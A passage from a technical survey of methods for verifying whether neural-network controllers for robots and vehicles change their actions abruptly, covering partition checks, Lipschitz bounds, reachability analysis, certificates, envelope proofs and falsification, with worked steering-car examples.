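2. Train an encoder that compresses each state, a decoder that reconstructs it, and a third network that predicts the next compressed state.
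3. Divide the latent space into boxes, keep those near encoded states, and use the predictions to draw arrows between them.
4. Encode any new starting state and look up whether its box leads to success.

For a simple 12-dimensional example, the grid shrinks from about two million boxes to about two thousand. The next table gives the results with a two-dimensional latent space. Precision is the share of predicted successes that did succeed, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method predicted.

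| System | Inputs | Trajectories | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% |

The results for the two large systems appear as good as those for the small ones, but the large systems' controllers already succeed from 80 to 90 per cent of starting states. With a three-dimensional latent space, the humanoid analysis had a precision of 89 per cent even though it labelled the entire valid space a success. The pendulum and cart-pole results are stronger evidence, because those controllers succeed from only 15 to 35 per cent of starting states. When the hand had to lift the cube, a harder task, precision fell to 65 per cent.

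The compression removes any guarantee, since the encoder can place very different states in the same box. *MORALS* also needs recordings from near the boundary between success and failure, and it predicts outcomes, not changes in action. A tester could label each latent box with the controller's action and look for neighbouring boxes whose actions differ sharply. But states in neighbouring latent boxes may be far apart in the original state space, so the tester would still have to confirm each contrast by finding two real states at most δ apart that show it.

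### Sparse grids

A sparse grid has fewer points than a full grid because it combines several smaller grids, each finely spaced along some axes and coarsely spaced along the others, instead of using fine spacing along every axis at once. In *Graph-Instructed Neural Networks for Sparse Grid-Based Discontinuity Detectors*, the four-input sparse grid has 401 points, while a full grid with the same finest spacing has 17⁴ = 83,521.

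After marking the points closest to a jump, the detector centres a smaller sparse grid on each of them and repeats until the grids reach a minimum size. On four test functions with two inputs, it used between 11,700 and 15,400 evaluations, and nearly all the marked points were correct. With four inputs, it used 13.1 million evaluations, about as many as a full grid with 60 points per axis, and 93.5 per cent of the marked points were correct. This percentage doesn't count parts of the surface that the detector missed, so it can't show that an area without marked points has no jumps. Generating training data for the four-input detector would have taken days without parallel computing, but other people can reuse the trained detector.

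Zhang and colleagues start from one point inside the region that the surface encloses and use bisection to measure the distance to the surface in different directions, instead of filling the neighbourhood of the surface with points. This distance usually varies smoothly with direction, so a few hundred directions can be enough. On a heat-flow model with three uncertain parameters, the error fell to 0.001 after 4,116 evaluations.

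They tested versions of this method with up to ten inputs. The method finds one surface at a time, and no straight line from the starting point can cross that surface more than once. In one of their examples, a badly placed starting point left part of the estimated surface in the wrong place, and further sampling did not correct it. Choosing a good starting point may be hard for a tester who doesn't already know roughly where the jump is.

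### Inputs that hardly matter

Sparse grids work best when only a few inputs affect the jump. *Characterization of discontinuities in high-dimensional stochastic problems on adaptive sparse grids* (2011) shows that the number of evaluations then grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The method in *Local and Dimension Adaptive Sparse Grid Interpolation and Quadrature* (2011) concentrates points on the most influential inputs and can handle non-smooth functions of hundreds of variables if few of them matter, but it is still less accurate near discontinuities.

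A tester with access to the weights can drop inputs that have little effect on the action without losing the guarantee. Suppose an input has a range of width r and its gain never exceeds g in absolute value. Fixing the input at the middle of its range changes any action by at most gr/2, and the difference between two actions by at most gr. The controller therefore passes if it passes the test on the remaining inputs with the threshold lowered from J to J − gr. For example, if the gain is at most 0.01 rad per metre and the range is four metres, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.76 rad.

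A box check can use fewer boxes by leaving some inputs undivided. Each box then spans the full range of those inputs, so the computed bounds on the controller's actions include their effect. If only four of 12 inputs need dividing, the grid shrinks from 7 × 10²² boxes to 41 million.

The limit on the gain has to hold over the whole domain, because an input that matters only in a small region may look irrelevant in samples. Dropping that input would then hide the fault. The effects of several weak inputs can also add up to the threshold if all of them are dropped. Twenty inputs like the one in the example would account for the full 0.8 rad.

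### Camera images

A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 input values. Halving the range of each value once would give 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Most of these boxes contain only pixel patterns that no camera would ever record.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) instead vary the physical state shown in the image, which for the acrobot is the angles of its two links. They divide the scene into moving parts, bound each pixel by linear functions of the angles, and combine the parts into bounds on the whole image. They then propagate these image bounds through the controller, using linear bounds again, to compute an enclosure of the action.

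Bounding a 100 × 100 image over one set of states took 4.3 seconds for a pendulum, 17.3 for a cart and pole, and 26.2 for the acrobot. At those speeds, 80 intervals of the pendulum's angle would take about six minutes. A grid of 6,400 boxes for the acrobot's two angles would take about 47 hours, not counting the time to bound the controller. Narrower intervals take less time, so these estimates may be too high.

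The result, however, covers only the image changes in the model. The method of Estornell and colleagues requires a known state, a model of the system's motion and a scene that divides into separate parts, so it suits simulators better than real cameras. Finding no problems for their pendulum would not rule out problems caused by glare or a dirty lens. Their bounds were also looser for larger images, particularly for the acrobot.

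### What is feasible in 2026

The largest published examples differ greatly in what they establish. Some do not search for abrupt changes, but the computing resources they used indicate how much such a search would need.

| Method | Inputs | Reported cost | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cubes, Genin and colleagues | 3 | 185,000 cubes checked | yes |
| Adaptive boxes, Katz and colleagues | 4 | 656 seconds | yes |
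| Linear regions, Vincent and Schwager | 5 | 20 to 32 seconds per proof | yes, apart from rounding |
| Sparse-grid detector, *Graph-Instructed Neural Networks* | 4 | 13.1 million evaluations | no |
| Distances to a surface, Zhang and colleagues | 10 | up to about a million evaluations | no |
| Latent Morse graph, *MORALS* | 96 | 3,072 trajectories | no |
| Image bounds, Estornell and colleagues | 30,000 pixel values | 4 to 26 seconds per set of states | yes, for the modelled scene |

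A partition check can realistically cover the whole domain of a small controller with up to about five inputs, or more if only a few of them need their ranges split. For a controller that reads camera images, a proof is feasible only in a simple simulated scene with a few varying quantities.

For a large robot policy that reads several cameras and dozens of joint sensors, none of these methods can rule out abrupt changes across the whole input space. A tester can still search for them around recorded states by varying a few physical quantities in a simulator. Testing every combination of ten values for each of three quantities, around each of 100 recorded states, requires 100,000 runs of the policy, which takes less than three hours if each run takes a tenth of a second. If the search finds no abrupt changes, that result applies only to the states tested.

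## How partition methods compare with other ways of verifying controllers

A partition check finds where in the input space a controller's action changes abruptly. Other verification methods check different properties, such as how fast the action can change with the input anywhere, or whether a car steered by the controller ever hits an obstacle, so the same controller can pass one test and fail another.

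### Lipschitz bounds

A controller whose Lipschitz constant is at most J/δ has no abrupt change. At J = 0.8 rad, the steering network's true constant of 50 radians per metre rules out abrupt changes for any δ up to 1.6 cm, but the product of its layer norms, which gives an upper bound of 100 radians per metre, rules them out only up to 8 mm. The overestimate can be much larger in deeper networks. If each of ten layer norms overstates the layer's stretching by a factor of √2, the product is 32 times too large.

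LipSDP, a more precise method, considers all the neurons together. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices. For the steering network, the argument is short enough to write out. Let two positions be Δ apart, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. The input to each ReLU changes by 50Δ. A ReLU's output never moves against its input or further than its input, so a and b both lie between 0 and 50Δ. This means that a(50Δ − a) and b(50Δ − b) are never negative, and therefore

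(a − b)² ≤ (a − b)² + 2a(50Δ − a) + 2b(50Δ − b) = 100Δ(a + b) − (a + b)² ≤ (50Δ)².

The change in steering angle is a − b, so it is at most 50Δ, which gives the exact constant. The solver finds the multipliers (both 2 here) that make the final bound as small as possible. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that LipSDP does not scale to large networks.

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant doesn't show where the controller is steep. A constant of 50, for example, doesn't show that the steep part is two centimetres wide and lies at the centre of the road. A tester can find it by bounding the gain separately in each box. Li and colleagues explain how the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN does this. It adds steps to the network that compute its gradient by the chain rule, then bounds the gradient like any other output. This is a partition check on gains, and the computation it needs grows with the number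 of boxes, as in other partition checks.

For a network with many inputs, the product of the layers' norms may be the only practical way to prove that there are no abrupt changes. It needs one calculation per layer, and the resulting bound holds for every δ. However, it cannot prove that an abrupt change exists, and it does not work for a discontinuous controller, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

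### The δ and J test as a query on two copies of the network

A network verifier usually takes a network, a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The δ and J test compares two inputs, so the tester builds a larger network that contains two copies of the controller. Its inputs are a position p and an offset d, and its output is

D(p, d) = u(p + d) − u(p).

The verifier must then prove that, for every p from −2 to 2 m and every d from −δ to δ, either p + d is off the road or D is at most J. Swapping the two positions reverses the sign of D, so the verifier doesn't need to check separately for large negative values. If the controller has several inputs, p and d become vectors.

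Li and colleagues use the same construction to check contraction. They compare the motion of the closed-loop system at x + δ with its motion at x, over a box that contains both x and δ. Their verifier accepts only boxes, so they also count the condition as satisfied when x + δ is outside the domain.

Several kinds of solver can handle this query. A satisfiability solver searches for a p and d with D above J. It sets each ReLU to on or off, uses linear arithmetic to test whether any inputs fit that setting, and backtracks if none do. The two copies of the steering network together have four ReLUs, so there are 16 settings. Nine of these are possible at δ = 0.05, one for each ordered pair of the network's three linear regions. A mixed-integer program maximises D, so it returns the largest change, 1 rad, and the two positions that produce it. Both approaches are complete apart from rounding,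 but Li and colleagues say they typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

For control problems, alpha-beta-CROWN usually works in this order:

1. Search for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. This method starts from many inputs, moves each one in the direction that brings it closest to a violation, and puts it back in the permitted box if it leaves.
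2. If the search finds nothing, compute linear bounds for the whole box.
3. If these bounds are inconclusive, run branch-and-bound on the box, and search each piece for counterexamples as well.

The last step is also a partition method, but its cells contain pairs of inputs. For the steering network with δ = 0.05, D is exactly zero when p is at least 0.06 m, because both ReLUs are on in both copies. D is also zero when p is at most −0.06 m, so only the remaining 3 per cent of the road needs further cuts.

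Bounding D directly also avoids the false alarms that wide boxes cause when neighbours are compared. For example, where the action is 10p, comparing 5 cm boxes gives a false alarm, even though D equals 10d, which is at most 0.5 rad. If no neuron changes state over that stretch, linear bounds prove this limit without any cuts.

The disadvantage is that the query has twice as many inputs as the controller. It also returns either a proof or a single pair of inputs, so to list all the abrupt changes, the tester has to exclude the area around each pair and run the query again.

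Checking local robustness, which fixes one position and varies only the offset, takes less computation. A local check detects the steering network's abrupt change if the fixed position is between 6 and 44 mm from the centre, on either side. These positions make up 1.9 per cent of the road, so a tester who chooses positions at random needs 157 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change.

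Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the property is local than when it is global. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that local robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but examine only a tiny fraction of the input space. For global properties, they cite contemporary work that handled networks of up to 100 ReLUs, and their own largest network had 270.

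Competitions give some guidance on which tool to use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports on eight teams competing on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

Even leading verifiers can fail on an unusual query. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) used alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum to try to prove that a network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear function of its input. About 80 per cent of the queries ended in a timeout or an error, even though alpha-beta-CROWN was given up to 12 hours. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that this was because the tools did not directly accept conditions that involve both inputs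 and outputs. The two-copy query compares only outputs, so it fits the usual format, but it is still worth trying on a small case first.

### Closed-loop reachability

A reachability tool starts with a set of states, bounds the controller's actions there, and computes a set that contains every possible state one control step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed.

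A controller with an abrupt change can pass this test, and one without an abrupt change can fail it. Suppose the obstacle is 0.6 m wide, the car reaches it after ten steps, and each step moves the car sideways by 0.2u metres. The rule "steer 0.5 if p ≥ 0, otherwise −0.5" is discontinuous at p = 0, but it always takes the car at least 1 m from the centre, so the car misses the obstacle. The controller u = 0.25p has no abrupt change, but a car that starts 5 cm from the centre is only 8 cm from the centre after ten steps, so it hits the obstacle.

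In this example, a continuous controller that steers some cars past the left of the obstacle and others past the right cannot be safe from every starting position. The final position varies continuously with the starting position, so some car that starts in between ends up in the middle. A controller can therefore meet a tester's requirements for both continuity and safety only if it steers all the cars past the same side.

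Sharp changes make computed reachable sets much less precise. If the car follows the discontinuous rule and starts between −0.02 and 0.03 m, then after ten steps it is either in a strip 2 cm wide on the right or in a strip 3 cm wide on the left. A tool that keeps a single box has to cover both strips and everything between them, from −1.02 to 1.03 m, so it reports a possible collision that can't happen. Cutting the starting set at p = 0 removes this false alarm, and a partition check can show where to cut.

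Steep ramps have a similar effect. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that the error in a computed box grows no faster than exponentially, and that its growth rate is at most

(growth rate of the physical system) + (effect of the action on the motion) × (steepness of the bounds on the action).

Their theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously. The car's sideways speed is then 2u metres per second, so on the steering ramp an error can grow at a rate as high as 2 × 50 = 100 per second. At that rate, an initial error could grow by a factor of about 22,000 in a tenth of a second. The real car moves sideways at no more than one metre per second, so such growth cannot last long on the ramp. For u = 0.25p, the factor over a tenth of a second is 1.05.

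The partitioning method limits how wide boxes grow by cutting them during the calculation. In each control interval, it follows a box for a short time and estimates how wide the box will be at the end of the interval. If the estimate is too wide, the method returns to the start of the interval and divides the box into 2ⁿ pieces, where n is the number of state variables. The pieces can reuse the network bounds computed for the original box, which saves time because computing those bounds is usually the slowest step.

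In a test on a simple system with two state variables and a small ReLU controller, the method took 0.83 seconds and produced a final set with an area of 0.0075. A uniform partition in another tool took 3.15 seconds and gave an area of 0.010. A branch-and-bound method based on LipSDP constants took 3.68 seconds and gave 0.012.

Controllers that act more often are also harder to verify, because every step adds some error to the computed sets. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They replaced the camera with a generative network and divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into 16,384 cells. With one action per second, they proved with a standard analysis that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90 per cent of the cells. The share fell to 76 per cent with ten actions per second and to zero with 100.

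Their alternative treats the controller as if it acted continuously. It fits a linear function to the network's output around each cell, adds a margin to cover the difference, and gives this simpler model to a reachability tool. The method covered 83 per cent of the cells. However, the verifiers failed to confirm these margins in about 80 per cent of cases, so most of this result is not fully proved. The method would also handle abrupt changes poorly. In a cell with a true jump of 1 rad, the margin must be at least 0.5 rad because no line can be closer than that to both sides of the jump.

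A proof may also fail because of how the network was trained. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle, putting much more weight on keeping the computed reachable sets small when training the second. The two controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but the second had much tighter computed sets.

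The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for verifying neural controllers in closed loop. Five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) took part in 2025 with 12 benchmarks, and four took part in 2026, also with 12 benchmarks. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe CORA, JuliaReach and NNV as very accurate but too slow to run while the system is operating.

Reachability analysis checks directly for the harm that an abrupt change might cause, and it can ignore changes in states that the system never reaches. But it requires a model of the physical system, and its guarantee normally covers only a fixed period.

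### Certificates of stability and safety

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property of the system for all future time. A Lyapunov function proves stability. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step, so the system must approach the target. A barrier function proves safety. It is zero or positive on the safe states, and a condition on its rate of change prevents it from becoming negative.

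In discrete time, a Lyapunov proof doesn't need a continuous controller. Suppose a car p metres from the centre of the road steers −0.1p rad when it is within a metre of the centre, and 1 rad back towards the centre when it is further away. The steering angle u then jumps by 0.9 rad at p = 1. With the same sideways motion of 0.2u metres per step, p² still falls by at least 3.9 per cent at every step, so V = p² proves that the car returns to the centre. A δ and J check would fail this controller because of the jump.

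Li and colleagues show how to check such a condition with a verifier that accepts only boxes. The verifier checks that, for every state in the box, either V is at least some level ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. If this holds, every state in the box with V below ρ leads to the target. Their contraction certificate, by contrast, assumes that the closed-loop motion is continuous, so it excludes controllers with jumps that affect the motion. In continuous time, V must also be differentiable.

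Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, search for a Lyapunov function V with semidefinite programming. They describe each ReLU exactly with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, where z is its input and y its output. The physical system must be polynomial. They assume continuity only for the actions and neuron outputs that appear in V, so the controller need not be continuous if V depends on the state alone.

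They also show how a local search can go wrong. In the unstable system where x doubles at every step, V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative and decreases at every step for |x| up to 0.5. But V has a local maximum at the target, zero, so it decreases as the state moves away. The standard remedy is to also check that the target is inside a region where V is below some level, and that this region lies within the tested set.

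Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, use linear regions to prove that a set is invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it. The motion of a linear physical system is affine in each linear region, so the method cuts the boundary of the set along the edges of the regions and tests only the corners of the resulting pieces. The set is invariant if the motion at every corner points inwards or along the boundary, and it is not invariant if the motion at any corner points outwards, so the method is complete. It assumes that the network is continuous.

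The steering network passes a test of this kind when the forbidden set is the strip within 5 mm of the centre of the road. At the strip's edges, the car moves away from the centre at half a metre per second, so a car that starts outside the strip never enters it. Both edges are on the steep ramp, which drives the car away.

Jouret and colleagues measured how long this takes on a 2016 laptop. A robot with two state variables, whose network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, had 973 regions and took 21 minutes. A system with eight state variables had only 16 hidden neurons in its network, but it took 27 minutes because it had 8,120 regions. The method can skip regions that don't touch the boundary of the set.

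Certificates cover unlimited time, but they can be hard to find. Jouret and colleagues note that a failed search for a barrier function doesn't show whether one exists.

### Proofs based on a control envelope

Teuber and colleagues avoid the search for a certificate by starting from an existing safety proof. The proof covers a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. An envelope for cruise control might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only at a sufficient distance. Their method has four steps:

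1. Prove in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine programs with physical motion, that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe indefinitely.
2. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions.
3. Use a network verifier to look for a state covered by the proof in which the network's action breaks the formula.
4. If there is none, the original safety proof also holds for the network.

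These formulas often contain polynomials, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Mosaic, the part of the method that handles this mismatch, replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and divides the input space so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same part repeatedly. If the verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic examines the linear region around it. The network is affine there, so an exact solver can determine whether the violation is real.

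The method doesn't require a continuous controller. Teuber and colleagues tested it on VerticalCAS networks, which choose the advisory with the best score. They assumed that the intruder was in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory. Two of the eight networks tested were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and listing every region with violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. A near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

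A partition check on the same networks would flag both safe and dangerous reversals. The envelope proof distinguishes between them and covers unlimited time. It is the strongest guarantee described here, but it depends on a suitable proven envelope and an accurate physical model.

### Falsification

Falsification searches for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification but find bugs effectively.

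The simplest version tries random pairs of inputs. On the steering network with δ = 0.05 and J = 0.8, about one random pair in 280 is a counterexample, so the search soon succeeds. Gradient descent rarely helps, because the action is constant outside the ramp and the gradient is therefore zero for 99 per cent of random pairs. If a controller chooses among discrete actions, the gradient is zero everywhere, although a tester with access to the scores for each action can follow their gradients instead.

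Good average performance is poor evidence that a controller is safe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, and they discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. A search for such gusts might also have found the problem, but no number of failed searches would have proved the controller safe.

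Falsification can test the complete program, including cameras, filters and memory, without access to the weights. The tester chooses how many runs to do, and any counterexample that recurs in a repeat run is conclusive.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Question | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition check | Where does the action change abruptly? | Proves absence if the enclosures are sound; samples prove only presence | Weights for enclosures, queries for samples | Grows exponentially with the inputs that need dividing |
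| Lipschitz bound | How steep can the controller be? | Can prove absence but not presence | Weights | Low for the product of norms, high for LipSDP on large networks |
| Two-copy query | Is there an abrupt change anywhere? | Proves absence or gives a pair of inputs | Weights | High; twice as many inputs |
| Closed-loop reachability | Can the system reach a bad state within a set time? | Proves that it can't; an alarm may be false | Weights and a model of the system | Grows with the number of steps and the steepness of the controller |
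| Certificate | Does the system stay safe, or settle, indefinitely? | Proof if the search succeeds; failure is usually inconclusive | Weights and a model of the system | Seconds to hours for small systems |
| Envelope proof | Does every action obey a rule already proved safe? | Safety for unlimited time, or a list of violations | Weights, a model and a proved envelope | Minutes to hours for 270 ReLUs |
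| Falsification | Can a search find a violation? | Proves presence only | Queries or a simulator | As much as the tester chooses |

A Lipschitz bound is worth computing first, because it takes little effort and may prove that no pair of inputs violates the δ and J test. If it doesn't, the tester should search for such a pair.

If the search finds no abrupt change and the network is small, the two-copy query can prove that none exists. It suits controllers whose actions vary smoothly over wide ranges, where comparing neighbouring boxes would produce many false alarms.

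Partitioning is the best choice when the tester needs to know where abrupt changes occur, for example to decide which part of the input space needs retraining. It handles true discontinuities and discrete actions, and a sound check that runs out of time still produces a list of boxes that contain no abrupt changes. Partitioning can cover the whole domain when the controller has up to about five inputs.

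Reachability is suited to checking for collisions during a manoeuvre of fixed length, and a certificate or an envelope proof is suited to checking for them in a system that runs indefinitely. None of these methods can replace the δ and J check when the concern is actuator wear or passenger comfort, because a safe system can still change its actions abruptly.

For a large policy with camera inputs, falsification is usually the only way to test the complete system. The tester should report which states the search covered and how many runs it made, so that nobody mistakes a search that found no failures for proof that none exist.

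## Deciding whether an abrupt change is harmful and what to do about it

The pair of inputs that confirms an abrupt change doesn't show that the change does any harm, and in some tasks removing it makes the controller more dangerous. A tester can work through four questions in this order:

1. Can the system reach the states on both sides of the change? Recorded trajectories can show that it does, and a reachability tool can sometimes prove that it can't. If it can't, the change can stay.
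2. Do noise or delay make the controller switch back and forth across the change?
3. Do trajectories that start on the two sides end differently? The tester should simulate both inputs of the confirmed pair and several points between them, because the worst outcome may lie in the middle.
4. Does the task require a different action on each side?

### Switching back and forth

Control engineers call rapid, repeated switching chattering. Whether a jump causes it depends on which way the two actions push the system. Suppose a car should return to the centre of an empty road. It steers 0.5 rad right when it is left of the centre and 0.5 rad left when it is right of the centre. Each control step moves it sideways by 0.2u metres, which is 0.1 m here. A car at 0.03 m moves to −0.07 m, then back to 0.03 m, and so on. Its steering reverses by 1 rad at every step, even with a perfect sensor. If each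 action takes effect one step late, the car swings between −0.17 and 0.13 m, three times as far, and its steering reverses every three steps.

The steering network pushes the car away from the centre instead, so the car normally leaves the ramp and never returns. Noise can still trap a vehicle with this kind of controller. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a controller to steer a vehicle past an obstacle at constant forward speed. It learned to go left from the left half of the road and right from the right half. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured sideways position, vehicles that started at 0.15 and −0.15 passed the obstacle, but one that started at 0 crashed into it. Near the line between the two halves, noise kept making the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side, so it kept turning back and drove almost straight ahead.

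In the other task, the controller moves a point around a circle to a target. Both directions are equally good when the point is directly opposite the target, and with the same amount of noise, the point was still stuck there after four seconds. These are individual simulations, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

De Priester and colleagues say that arbitrarily small noise can cause such a failure. That is true of a controller that acts continuously, but one that acts in steps has some protection. If the car follows the rule "steer 0.5 if p ≥ 0, otherwise −0.5" and moves 10 cm per step, a sensor error below 5 cm can't hold it at the centre, because a single step takes it far enough from the centre for the sensor to identify the correct side. At 100 steps per second, each step covers only 1 cm, and in the worst case an error of 5 mm is enough to hold the car there.

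### Why some tasks require a jump

Zou and colleagues prove that for some tasks every continuous controller fails from at least one starting state. Their proof depends on whether a set of states is contractible, which they define to mean that every loop in the set can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the permitted states. A loop around an obstacle can't do this, because it would have to pass through the obstacle.

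Suppose that the controller and the physical motion are both Lipschitz continuous, that every trajectory avoids the obstacle, and that every trajectory is in the goal set at time T. Suppose also that the goal set is contractible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any loop of starting states and let them all move forward in time together. Because the motion is continuous, they still form a loop at every later moment.
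2. No trajectory touches the obstacle, so the moving loop never touches it either.
3. At time T the whole loop is inside the goal set, where it can shrink to a point.

The original loop can therefore shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. Zou and colleagues prove this for the "reachable tuple", the set of all state-time pairs that the controller produces from the permitted starting points.

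Their first theorem is that if the best solution has a reachable tuple that isn't contractible, no continuous controller can achieve it. On the road, the best solution sends cars that start on the left past the left side of the obstacle and cars that start on the right past the right side. A loop can run along a left-hand trajectory to the goal, across the goal set to the end of a right-hand trajectory, back along that trajectory to its start, and across the starting positions to where the loop began. This loop surrounds the obstacle, so it can't shrink to a point. A continuous controller therefore has to send all the cars past the same side, and some of them take a longer detour.

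The second theorem shows that no continuous controller succeeds from every start if the set of starting states isn't contractible but the goal set is. For example, a robot might start anywhere around a pillar and have to reach a charging point on one side of it.

A smooth controller that fails to reach the goal doesn't have to collide. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees*, construct one that avoids all collisions and reaches the goal from almost every start. It takes the velocity that a simple goal-seeking controller would choose, and near an obstacle it gradually removes the part that points towards the obstacle. From a few exceptional starts, the robot stops at a point where the remaining velocity is zero. Under a condition on the obstacle's curvature, these points are unstable, so a small push sets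 the robot moving again. But this robot can choose any velocity, including zero, which a car that can't brake in time can't do.

### How smoothing can make a controller less safe

The theorems cover both steep and gentle ramps because they require only a finite Lipschitz constant. They don't determine how many starts fail, which depends on the gain. Suppose the car reaches a 0.6 m wide obstacle after ten steps and steers at an angle equal to the gain times p, limited to 0.5 rad in either direction. With a gain of 50, this controller is the steering network.

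| Gain (rad/m) | Abrupt for δ = 0.05 m and J = 0.8 rad? | Starts that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | within 0.5 nanometres of the centre |
| 16 | no | within 1 micrometre |
| 5 | no | within 0.4 mm |
| 1 | no | within 4.8 cm |
| 0.25 | no | within 18 cm |

Of the five controllers, only the safest fails the δ and J check. Making the ramp gentler removes the abrupt change but widens the range of starting states that lead to a collision.

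Zou and colleagues found this kind of fault in controllers trained to drive a simulated car in two tasks. In one, the car had to go around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left, and the car had to either accelerate to pass first or slow down to let it through. They compared their mixture policy, which acts on the most probable of its candidate actions, with two ordinary continuous policies. The mixture policy and the better continuous policy earned similarly high returns, and both appeared to satisfy the safety constraints when tested from random starts.

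They then started the car at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 m from the centre of the road. The mixture policy switched sides abruptly within these two centimetres and avoided the obstacle, while the continuous policy changed its steering smoothly between the two sides and violated the constraint. Zou and colleagues explain that such starts make up a tiny part of the state space, so random tests almost never include one.

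They also tested both kinds of policy on a wheeled warehouse robot that drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the middle. With the mixture policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. They don't report how many runs they made, so the test shows that the fault occurs on hardware but not how often.

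### Thresholds and full-power control

Jumps also appear where no obstacle divides the paths. The fastest way to move an object to a target and stop it there is usually to accelerate at full power and then brake at full power. This is called bang-bang control, and the action jumps at the switch. Limits on the action can have the same effect in other fields. In *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, a pension fund pays out within fixed limits, and the best withdrawal policy switches between the minimum and the maximum.

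The same paper proves that continuous networks can approach the best possible result in such problems as the networks and the training sample grow. The proof requires that, under the best policy, the state has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. This fails if, for example, every run starts at a threshold. The result also concerns averages, so the controller can still do badly from a few starting points, such as those near the centre of the road.

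Controllers can also approach bang-bang behaviour outside the range of states they trained on. *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies tanh networks without constant terms that control an object's acceleration from its position and velocity. For states far from the origin, nearly every neuron in the first layer saturates at −1 or 1. The action then depends almost entirely on the direction of the state vector and changes only in narrow strips along straight lines through the origin.

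The ideal switching line is curved because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a straight line can cause overshooting. Suppose the object accelerates and brakes at 5 m/s² and starts braking when its distance from the target in metres equals its speed in metres per second. If it starts from rest 20 m away, it begins to brake 10 m from the target and stops exactly on it. If it starts from rest 100 m away, it begins to brake 27 m from the target but needs 73 m to stop, so it overshoots by 46 m. A check limited to the training range would miss this overshoot, so the partition should cover every state that may occur in operation.

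### Faults behind a good average

We can't answer any of the four questions from a high average return. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for starting states from which a high-scoring controller never brings the system to its target. They used an evolutionary search to find the starting states with the largest penalties, then verified the resulting trajectories with interval arithmetic. In some cases they proved that the system repeats the same cycle forever.

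One test controller was a short published formula that swings up a pendulum. Over 100 episodes of 200 steps, it averaged −150 (zero is the best possible score), almost the same as a deep network's −149. With a slightly different numerical method in the simulator, the formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. Under the changed method, from the worst starting state found for each controller, the formula scored −5,391 over 1,000 steps and the network scored −401.

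The formula divides by the cosine of the pendulum's angle, which changes sign when the pendulum is horizontal. At almost every speed, the torque therefore jumps there from one limit to the other. This jump is not necessarily the cause of the endless cycles, because Cyranka and colleagues also found such cycles in formulas without any division. One of those formulas gives zero torque when the pendulum hangs straight down, so the pendulum never moved. It scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is 1,000 times −π², the penalty for hanging in that position.

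The study is therefore good evidence that averages hide local faults, but it doesn't show that jumps cause them. Its search method is still useful for the third question, because a tester can run the same kind of search on starting states near a confirmed change to find the one with the worst outcome.

### Smoothing during training

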